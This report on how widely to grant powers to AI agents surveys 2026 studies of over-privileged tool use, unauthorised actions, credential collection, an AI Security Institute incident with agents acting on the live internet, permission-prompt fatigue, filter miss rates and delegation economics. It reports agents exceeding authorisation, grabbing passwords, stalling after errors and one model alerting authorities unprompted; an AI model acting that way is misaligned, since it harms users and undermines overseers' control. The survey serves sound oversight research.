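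The conditions are only as reliable as the measurements they use. The enforcing software should get the traffic and error figures directly from the monitoring system. If it relies on the agent to report whether traffic is above 80%, the agent in effect decides whether it may add a server. Surapani and colleagues warn about access rules that rely on facts supplied by the model those rules are supposed to govern.

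On the evening when traffic rises tenfold, the agent adds two servers and pages the engineer with the price of the other six. The engineer can approve all six, fewer or none. The page gives the engineer more information than a message that reads only "Allow this action?", though the agent still has some influence over which log entries seem relevant.

### Who writes the list

The web shop's engineers could write this list in an afternoon, but most people who use an AI assistant won't write machine-readable rules. South and colleagues suggest having a language model write the rules for them. A user might ask that an agent read and write files about "projectAlpha" but stay out of the financial folders. The model turns this request into a formal policy that names the allowed files and denies access to a folder called "financials2023". The user then checks the policy, corrects it if necessary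 and approves it.

South and colleagues acknowledge several ways this can go wrong. The model may misunderstand an ambiguous term such as "sensitive data", and the user may not notice. In their example, a spreadsheet of salaries inside the projectAlpha folder might remain readable because its name doesn't mention finance. Instructions can also become outdated when somebody adds new files. An attacker could hide text in a document to make the model draft a wider policy than the user wanted.

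Reviewing the policy gives users only limited protection, because they can miss excessive permissions. If a long draft contains five, and the user has an independent 90% chance of spotting each one, the user finds all five only 59% of the time. Users are also less likely to discover an excessive permission later than a missing one, because a missing permission soon leaves the agent stuck.

The problem is worse if the agent drafts its own policy, much as Victorian founders wrote their own objects clauses. Even an honest agent might ask for too much if it tries to anticipate every difficulty. It might request the power to spend money in case server capacity runs short, an administrator's login in case a restart fails, and permission to change the list in case it has forgotten something.

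A separate model could write the first draft of the list from the user's description of the task, without seeing the agent's requests. That removes the agent's direct influence, though the two models may share habits if they had similar training. The user could also start with a very short list and add entries when the log of refused acts shows a need. But the agent affects that log, because it chooses what to attempt. If it tries to buy servers every evening, the log will soon contain thirty refusals, and an engineer who only counts them may conclude that the agent needs a spending power.

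## Do AI agents keep within the powers they are given?

Several experiments from 2026 measured what AI agents do when nothing forces them to hold back. Some tested whether an agent uses more power than its task needs, and others tested whether it does things its principal never authorised. If the web shop let its agent restart either one server or all of them, restarting them all to fix one would be excessive but authorised. Renting a third server when the list allows only two would be unauthorised, even if the shop badly needed it.

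### Picking a more powerful tool than necessary

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 test scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six tools, of which three are narrow and three have wider access, make more lasting changes or skip a safeguard. For example, an agent checking a calendar might have one tool that only reads the calendar and another that can also open the user's emails and files. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task by itself, so the agent never needed a more powerful one.

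The agent had up to five turns, and the narrow tools returned temporary errors such as a failed connection. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

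Errors made GPT-5.2 much more likely to use a powerful tool. It started with one in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying a single narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. This is roughly what one would expect of an agent that cares only about finishing the task. Such an agent has no reason to prefer the narrow tool, so it will switch if an error makes the powerful one look even slightly more reliable.

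The most careful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, went wrong most often in scenarios where the powerful tool made a permanent change and a temporary one would have been enough. This weakness matters for resource acquisition. The web shop's agent would make a similar mistake if it kept its extra servers after the rush.

### What labels and instructions change

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models, for 27,456 runs. In their main test, the first call to each narrow tool always failed and the second always worked, so an agent could finish every task with a narrow tool by retrying.

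Some agents saw a label on each tool, which gave its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Others got an instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same level after an error. Labels alone had their largest effect on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model:

| Help for the agent | Used a powerful tool before trying every narrow one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
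|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels cut over-privileged choices by 19.3 points, but mostly by delaying them. The agent tried each narrow tool once, got three errors, and then used a powerful tool. ToolPrivBench's usual measure doesn't count those cases, so it makes agents look more restrained than they are.

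Labels and the instruction together raised the share of tasks finished without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%, the biggest rise for any model. GPT-5.2 reached a higher share, 68.9%, with the instruction alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool under any condition, but with no help it completed only 19.9% of tasks. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

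Parkinson and colleagues also tested whether any extra text would have the same effect. Labels giving each tool's typical response time didn't reduce over-privileged choices on any model, and raised them by 12 points on DeepSeek-v3.2, so the content of the privilege labels matters. But the labels in the main test separated narrow tools from powerful ones perfectly, which a company's own labels probably wouldn't do.

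Most of this behaviour seems to be a reaction to failure rather than a general preference for powerful tools. When every tool worked the first time, two smaller Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8% and 6% of scenarios. When tools failed, they did so prematurely in 57% and 63%. Parkinson and colleagues didn't run the error-free test on the larger models.

### Training agents to use less power

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to teach this kind of restraint. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after training them to refuse harmful requests. One model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only slightly, from 68.8% to 62.5%.

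Training models directly to follow least privilege worked better. Yang and colleagues first gave models examples of choosing a narrow tool, then rewarded them for finishing tasks without a powerful one. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from about 65% to 27%, with little loss on general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, used a more detailed measure. They score each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: whether it changes data, runs code, reaches outside systems, reads secrets, affects many things or has lasting effects. Let z be the highest score the agent reaches on each dimension during a run, and z* the level that the task needs. The excess on each dimension is

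Δ = max(z − z*, 0)

and the training penalises it. An agent that only has to read a bug report and suggest a fix needs no power to change files, so any edit counts as excess. A blocked attempt counts too, which makes this a measure of what the agent is inclined to do as well as what it is able to do.

After training on 1,500 tasks, a small Qwen model finished 98.5% of test runs without using excess power, up from 64.4%. Most of that gain came from the model getting better at completing tasks, since the share of runs it finished rose from about 69% to 99%. The share of all runs that it finished while using excess power fell from 4.6% to 0.8%.

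The restraint didn't carry over to ToolPrivBench, where the model's rate was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. Tu and Tu then trained it on another 400 tasks, half of them in ToolPrivBench's style. The rate fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% when the model was also instructed to use least privilege. A company that trains an agent this way probably shouldn't expect the same restraint with unfamiliar tools.

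### Acting without authority

No agent in ToolPrivBench exceeded its grant, since each was free to use all six tools. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do things the user didn't authorise. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 real cases of this from news reports, online forums and other sources.

In an example from one paper, a user asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent does so but also archives and deletes some of them. Those emails turn out to be unimportant, so a test that checked only for harm would not detect a problem.

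For each task, Zhang and colleagues specified in advance what counted as finishing it and which actions were unauthorised. The test software didn't block those actions, but the agent could always finish the task without them. The agent could also ask a simulated user, who refused any unauthorised action it proposed.

They ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, which are the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step. Agents did something unauthorised in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3.

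These figures don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because the tasks recreate situations in which agents had overstepped before. They may also miss some violations, since the AI judge checked only for the actions on each task's list. The judge's verdicts matched a human reviewer's in 97 of 100 runs. In one of the disagreements, a user had asked the AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venues and ticket types, which the human reviewer considered unauthorised and the judge classed as harmless context.

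Agent configurations that finished more tasks exceeded their authority about as often as those that finished fewer. The overall rate was 19.1% with more reasoning and 19.3% with less, though GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell by about three percentage points with more reasoning and Claude Sonnet 5's rose by about the same amount.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious text (17.6%). The ordinary pressures included a vague instruction, an outdated instruction, and a permitted route that took more steps than an unauthorised shortcut. A clear list of powers would help with the vague instruction, but it wouldn't reduce the pressure to take the shortcut.

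Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't show that asking prevents violations, since cautious agents may be more likely both to ask and to stay within their authority. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorised act.

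Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every configuration. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of a violation, about 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.192)³ ≈ 0.47

Only 24.3% did. The same agents therefore tend to overstep on the same tasks, so a company that tries its agent on a realistic task a few times has a fair chance of finding the problem before it matters.

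### Whether stating the scope helps

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, came closer to testing how the wording of a grant affects an agent. They wrote two versions of each of 76 programming tasks, identical except that one contained a statement headed "Scope of consent". They ran both versions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with three models. Removing the statement raised the share of runs with an unauthorised action from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7, and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

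Spelling out an agent's powers had a much smaller effect in a larger test. Qu and colleagues generated 500 scenarios that also varied in writing style, number of files and other details. GLM-4.6 overstepped 14.4% of the time when the prompt didn't mention any boundary, 12.2% when a project file hinted at one, and 11.8% when the prompt explicitly stated what was out of scope. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Results on the original 76 tasks were also rather unstable. Without the statement, MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of them in one version of the test and 6.6% in another.

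The explicit prompts in the larger test were also closer to prohibitions than to a list of powers, since they listed what was out of scope. They left unclear whether unlisted actions were allowed.

The choice of harness had a bigger effect in these tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source alternative. Qu and colleagues think this is because OpenHands is more likely to stop and ask, but they had switched off the formal confirmation step in every product, so the exact cause is unclear. Later in the year, Zhang and colleagues found almost no gap between harnesses, with 18.1% for OpenHands and 19.6% for Anthropic's agent software. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't strictly conflict, but a company shouldn't count on a particular harness to keep its agent within its powers.

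*SNARE* (2026) reports that, in a separate set of programming tests, agents took unauthorised actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless requests. This rate is close to Zhang and colleagues', but probably by coincidence, because the software behind the *SNARE* tests adapts its scenarios to bring out this behaviour.

### Agents on the live internet

Agents have also acted without authority outside simulations. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve cyber security challenges when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

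According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, 17 of the 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of seven models in the runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent behaved persistently and perhaps deceptively towards a real person, though nobody had specifically told it to. AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

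The incident shows that agents sometimes exceed a task's limits when they have the means, but it is weaker evidence about what they wanted, because AISI had asked them to attack something and had turned off their safety filters. It is also unclear how much the model realised that it was dealing with real people. An agent that mistakes a real organisation for part of an exercise has misjudged where its authority ends, rather than knowingly ignored the limit.

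The agents could reach outsiders because AISI had given them internet access, to match the tools a human attacker would have. In the notation used earlier, A was much larger than P, and AISI was relying on the agents to stay inside P. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened control of internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI describes the incident as one of several in which agents under evaluation did things their operators hadn't intended.

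### Evidence about acquiring resources

Most of the unauthorised actions in these studies had little to do with gaining resources. Deleting a file or posting on a forum, for example, does not make an agent more powerful.

The clearest exceptions involve passwords. Qu and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in which an agent might collect login details that nobody had given it. In a repeat of their main test, Claude Code did something out of scope in 27% of its runs on these scenarios, Codex CLI in 17%, OpenHands in 10% and Gemini CLI in 9%. In one case, a user asked the agent to put a service on a test system. The agent looked for a database password, saved it in a settings file and used it to finish the job.

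This is resource acquisition on a small scale, but the password served the agent's immediate task. Nothing suggests that the agent was building up access for later.

The same tests included 13 scenarios in which an agent might give itself administrator rights and 15 in which it might install something that keeps running afterwards. Qu and colleagues recorded no violations in either group, but they warn that their software can miss some kinds of action, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

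Short tests are also poorly suited to detecting accumulation. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes or 35 steps, which leaves hardly any time for a stockpile to become useful.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives the same agent the same task under both an enumerated grant and an open-ended one. The web shop would suit such a test. Both versions of the grant should state the goal, "keep the service up at reasonable cost", and mention the same five operations. One version would limit the agent to those five, while the other would present them as examples and allow the agent to do whatever else serves the goal. The two texts should match this closely because Parkinson and colleagues found that even irrelevant text can change what a model does.

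The experiment should also vary what the agent is able to do. Half the agents in each group would have working tools for renting more servers, opening accounts and borrowing money. For the other half, software would refuse those requests and record them. Let r be the average amount of money, computing power and access that an agent tries to obtain, including refused attempts. The effect of the wording on the agent's inclination is then

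r(goal, tools work) − r(list, tools work)

If this difference is close to zero, the list doesn't make agents less inclined to acquire resources, and any benefit comes from the software that enforces it. If it is large, the wording itself restrains them. Researchers should count requests for wider powers separately, because an agent with a list might stop taking resources and start asking for them.

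A few other details would make the result more informative:

- In some runs the agent should need no extra resources, in some they should help a little, and in some the shop should fail without them.
- Each run should cover several simulated weeks rather than a few minutes.
- Some agents should have reason to think that nobody is checking, which would help to separate those that accept their list from those that only fear a penalty.

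The experiment would have to be fairly large. Qu and colleagues had about 167 scenarios for each level of explicitness, and the rates at the two extremes were 14.4% and 11.8%. A simple comparison would need about 2,600 independent runs for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Giving the same agent both versions of every task would reduce that number, and the total would be well within the scale of the studies above.

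## What listed powers cost in usefulness

On the evening when traffic rose tenfold, the web shop lost orders because its agent could add only two servers. The most obvious drawback of an enumerated grant is that the agent refuses useful acts nobody listed. The company can reduce this problem by letting the agent ask, but then somebody has to spend time and attention answering. A longer, more precise list means fewer questions but takes work to write and keep current. People who get tired of answering questions and maintaining the list often grant the agent nearly everything, and lose most of the protection the list was meant to give.

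### Refusals and unfinished work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter that reviews a programming agent's actions in place of a person. A fixed list lets harmless operations through, such as reading files, and a model checks the riskier ones. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, a quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second check of the blocked actions reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. In a small set of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, the share the filter missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

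Even 0.4% adds up over a long task. If an agent takes 200 harmless actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

A refusal doesn't have to ruin the task, though. When Claude Code's filter blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way, so a wrong refusal usually leads to just one retry. A person is brought in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

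The filter's error rates depend heavily on how clear the task is. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test of the filter on 128 ambiguous scenarios. It blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8%) and missed 115 of the 142 it should have stopped (81.0%). Ordinary programming tasks are presumably clearer, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

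Agents can also fail to complete actions that a person has approved. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), this happened with 68 of 3,300 approved actions, or about 2%. One agent carried out a cancellation and then asked again about a second action that the user had already approved. No agent carried out a denied action in the 300 cases that tested this.

Better design can keep the loss of usefulness small. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested systems that tie each approval to one exact effect. The systems finished all 97 harmless tasks without wrongly refusing anything, and asked an average of 0.75 questions per task. But the approvers were simulated, so the tests didn't measure how much the questions would interrupt people's work.

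Telling an agent to be stricter about permissions is a cruder remedy. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) instructed agents that operate phones to deny any permission the task didn't strictly need. This improved some models' decisions considerably, but across the full set of tasks it made the agents safer and less useful.

### What approvals buy

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users of programming agents would have to answer hundreds of permission prompts in a session. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

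Anthropic's experiment is more worrying. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

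These figures come from a vendor, which published them to explain why it was making the filter the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described the same habit in their ordinary work. They clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

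People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve something bigger. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety, but users can at least see from a plan what the agent is going to do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

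Reviewers who approve actions one at a time can also miss a forbidden result that the agent assembles from permitted steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared showing reviewers an action's consequences with showing them a log of the same evidence. Reviewers who saw the consequences understood more, decided faster, and approved fewer unsafe actions, though the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in unsafe approvals.

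Asking users for approval less often does not always make an agent safer. *Approve What, Exactly?* simulated users who become more likely to approve with each prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing. The ranking of approval policies changed with the assumptions about user fatigue, so this is only weak evidence for any particular number of prompts.

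The time approvals take is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that business users of its automatic filter submit about 25% more code changes than others. Productive teams may have adopted the filter sooner, so it might explain only part of the difference.

### Writing the list, and giving up on it

Standing rules should save time, because the user decides once instead of every day. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another had a model review them, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting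 something and reading private information.

The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. They might have saved time over a month, since users write them only once. People with rules also blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then they usually said yes. Users had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group when asked.

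Five of the 18 actions fell outside the four categories in Yan's rules and ran automatically, so the rules weren't a true enumerated grant. Denying by default would have stopped those five, but it would also have led to more refusals or questions.

Lists also need upkeep. Anthropic calls sandboxes, which confine an agent to an isolated part of a computer, "high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability. Surapani and colleagues mention a large number of new agent tools, which suggests how quickly a list can become outdated.

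Many users respond by writing very broad entries. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules such as "run anything in Python", which allow nearly as much. Such entries make a list almost open-ended, as the *Bell Houses* clause did with a company's objects. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

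If a list of powers is too tight, the user may abandon it, which leaves the agent with wider powers than a moderate list would have given it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions automatically.

Commercial products offer few alternatives to constant permission prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the main one is often review by a model that users can barely inspect or control. Many products also have an "always allow" button, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that it silently widens what the agent may do. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that vendors shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a wish for a permanent rule, since the user may just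 be tired.

### How wide a grant should be

Economists have studied how much discretion to give an agent since Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis in the 1970s. Melumad and Shibano (1991) and Alonso and Matouschek (2008) developed the theory further. In the standard model, the agent knows something the principal doesn't, but has slightly different goals. The principal can't pay the agent to behave, and can only choose which actions to permit. This model fits AI agents quite well, given that Kolt doubts financial incentives would work on them.

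Let θ be the right amount of some resource, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the agent sees θ. The principal wants the action a to equal θ, but the agent wants it to equal θ + b, so b measures how far their aims diverge. The principal's loss is (a − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

An agent with full discretion always takes b more than it should, and the loss is b². If the agent has no discretion, the principal fixes the amount at 1/2, the best single guess, and the average loss is 1/12.

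The principal can also set a cap c and let the agent choose anything up to it. The cap binds whenever θ is above c − b. The agent then takes exactly c, so the best c is the average value of θ in those cases:

c = (1 + c − b)/2, which gives c = 1 − b

Below that range, which has probability 1 − 2b, the agent still takes b too much and the loss is b². When the cap binds, θ is spread evenly over an interval of width 2b centred on the cap, and the average loss is (2b)²/12, or b²/3. Altogether the cap costs

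(1 − 2b) × b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − (4/3)b³

| Divergence b | Full discretion | Best cap | No discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0833 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.0747 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

If the agent's aims are close to the principal's, a cap is barely better than full discretion, and both are far better than no discretion. At b = 0.25, the loss with a cap is half the loss with no discretion. At b = 0.5, the agent always wants at least as much as the cap allows, so the principal might as well fix the amount.

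Even the best cap sometimes prevents the agent from using as much as the principal would have wanted. At b = 0.25 the best cap is 0.75, and the right amount exceeds that a quarter of the time. In this model, then, if the agent can always use the right amount, the principal has set the cap too high.

The right breadth depends both on how far the agent's aims diverge from the principal's and on how much the agent knows that the principal doesn't. If θ is spread over an interval of width w, discretion has value only when b is less than w/2. Suppose the web shop could need anything from zero to eight extra servers, and its agent likes to have two more than necessary. The best cap is six (ignoring that servers come in whole numbers). But if the company already knows it will need between four and six, it should order five.

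The principal might wonder whether a more complicated list would do better, such as allowing two servers or eight but nothing in between. Alonso and Matouschek's test, which *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates, uses a quantity called the backward bias. For each θ, take the gap between what the agent wants there and what the principal wants on average in all situations up to θ, and multiply it by the probability of being at or below θ. In this example it is

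T(θ) = θ × (θ + b − θ/2) = θ²/2 + bθ

T is strictly convex here, meaning that its slope keeps increasing, so the best permitted set has no gaps and a simple cap is enough.

When an agent makes several decisions, the principal can grant more useful discretion by limiting them jointly. Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, considers an agent that wants too much of two things by the same amount, b. If b is 1/2 or more, discretion over either one separately is worthless. But the principal can fix the total and let the agent choose the split, because its equal biases toward the two cancel out. With the total fixed at 1, the average loss is 1/24 per decision, half the loss from no discretion, however large b is. If a company's agent always wants more computing power for both the web pages and the database, the company could give it a fixed budget to divide between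 them.

Requiring approval for every act isn't necessarily better than discretion. In what economists call veto delegation, the agent proposes something and the principal accepts it or falls back on a default. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) reports Dessein's result that full discretion beats this arrangement unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One plausible reason is that a poorly informed principal rejects some good proposals. An engineer approving an AI agent's actions is in a better position than such a principal if they can check the logs before answering and don't just click through the prompts.

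### What the model leaves out

The model concerns how much of a listed thing the agent may have. Opening an account with a second hosting provider isn't a larger number of servers, so the shop can't use the calculation to decide whether to permit it. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) describes a version by Armstrong and Vickers that is closer to a list of powers, in which the agent finds separate options and the principal allows or forbids each. But the options still come from an assumed distribution, so this version is little help with a technique nobody has imagined.

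The agent in the model also obeys the cap. If it instead ignored the cap one time in five and took what it wanted, the average loss at b = 0.25 would rise only from 0.0417 to 0.0458. The increase is small because the worst the agent can do in the model is take slightly too much. A real agent that gets past a limit on servers by borrowing money in the company's name does a different kind of harm, which squared error measures poorly.

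*Random Cap* (2026) identifies constant bias as the more restrictive of the model's usual assumptions. An AI agent's bias may well vary. GPT-5.2, for instance, turned to powerful tools more often after errors. A principal who measured its bias when errors were rare would give it too much discretion when they were frequent.

The principal may also not know how likely different needs are. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) derives a grant for this case, with a guaranteed default and a randomly chosen amount of extra discretion. A guaranteed minimum with some adjustable room above it is a reasonable way to start with an unfamiliar agent, though few companies would want to set their server limit at random.

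### Rules and standards

Lawyers have a similar debate about rules and standards. "Drive no faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, and "drive no faster than is reasonable" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the main difference is when somebody works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, whereas a standard leaves drivers to guess and a court to decide afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply.

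It follows that rules make most sense for situations that come up often. Let R be the extra cost of writing a rule, and let s and r be the costs of applying the standard and the rule each time. The rule is cheaper over n uses if

n > R/(s − r)

Suppose an engineer takes two hours to write and test a precise entry for the web shop's list, after which the software applies it without the engineer's help. Without the entry, the engineer spends two minutes on each request. The entry makes up for the time spent writing and testing it after 60 requests, which takes two months if the request comes up every day and 60 years if it comes up once a year.

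The distinction between enumerated and open-ended grants doesn't exactly match the one between rules and standards. "Carry out routine maintenance" is a listed power but works as a standard, and an open-ended grant can contain precise rules in its prohibitions. Kaplow's argument is about how precise to make each part of a grant, whether the grant is enumerated or open-ended.

Administrative law offers a broader argument for leaving AI agents some discretion. Legislatures create expert agencies because the agencies know things legislators don't. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that Congress and the courts lose the benefits of delegation if they intervene too much in an agency's decisions, but that the agency may drift from its purpose if they never intervene.

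American law tries to manage this without listing every decision. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit about major questions. Courts check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, even when they can't judge the technical answer. Caputo suggests similar requirements for AI systems that help to govern AI. These requirements would also suit a business agent, but only if its stated reasons are the ones it acted on.

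### The case for judgment

A list of powers is least useful in situations nobody foresaw, and more capable agents will probably face more of them. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its October 2026 update to the Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

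Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update organises the Spec around five values, and quotes OpenAI calling the first, faithfulness to human intent, "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI sets firm boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both.

This looks like an open-ended grant with prohibitions, but its goal is unusual because the model serves what a particular person intends rather than trying to bring about some state of the world. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one that its models should pursue on their own. The difference matters for resource acquisition because an agent told to benefit humanity could always find a use for more money. If the agent is instead trying to do what the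 web shop's owner intends, it has to consider that the owner probably doesn't want it to take out a loan.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases its users "did not fully anticipate", while one that privately decides what somebody really wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. The model should therefore point out what the person may have overlooked and let them decide. Mowshowitz also notes a new provision against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which covers the loophole of asking a purchasing agent for servers. He was less happy that users can now override the section on controlling side effects.

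Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies even more on judgment. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions but generally favors explaining its reasons and cultivating good values. It argues that training a model to follow a narrow rule even where the rule serves nobody could teach the model something worse, such as caring more about protecting itself than about helping the person. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue.

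If that argument is right, a list can have a drawback that counting refusals would not reveal. But the argument applies mainly to rules that trainers build into the model. A company that uses separate software to block unlisted acts isn't training the agent, so it can have a strict list without this risk.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes, so a principal who relies on a model's judgment is relying on something OpenAI is still working on.

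### When readers disagree about the text

The main objection to the case for judgment is that readers interpret broad language differently. A model told to "minimize harm" might count only physical injury, or it might include emotional and reputational harm, and He and colleagues warn that it may switch between these readings unpredictably. One of Anthropic's early principles called for the response that was "less risky for humanity in the long run". He and colleagues suggest that a model could take this as a reason to act against its own user. They mention reports that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to alert the authorities to users' seriously immoral conduct, which Anthropic hadn't explicitly told it to do. They accept that a link with any one principle is hard to prove.

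Anthropic's filter has a similar difficulty. It recognised the danger in most of the dangerous actions it let through, but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

People disagree about broad language too, but legal systems have ways to limit the disagreement. Courts follow earlier decisions, higher courts correct lower ones, and agencies issue detailed regulations under vague statutes. He et al. accept that broad standards can be better when the future is uncertain. They argue that how well standards work depends on institutions like these, and that the methods used to train AI on written principles mostly lack them.

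Repeatedly revising ambiguous rules made models' judgments significantly more consistent. But such revision is drafting work, much like maintaining a list, and relying on judgment was supposed to save the principal some of that work.
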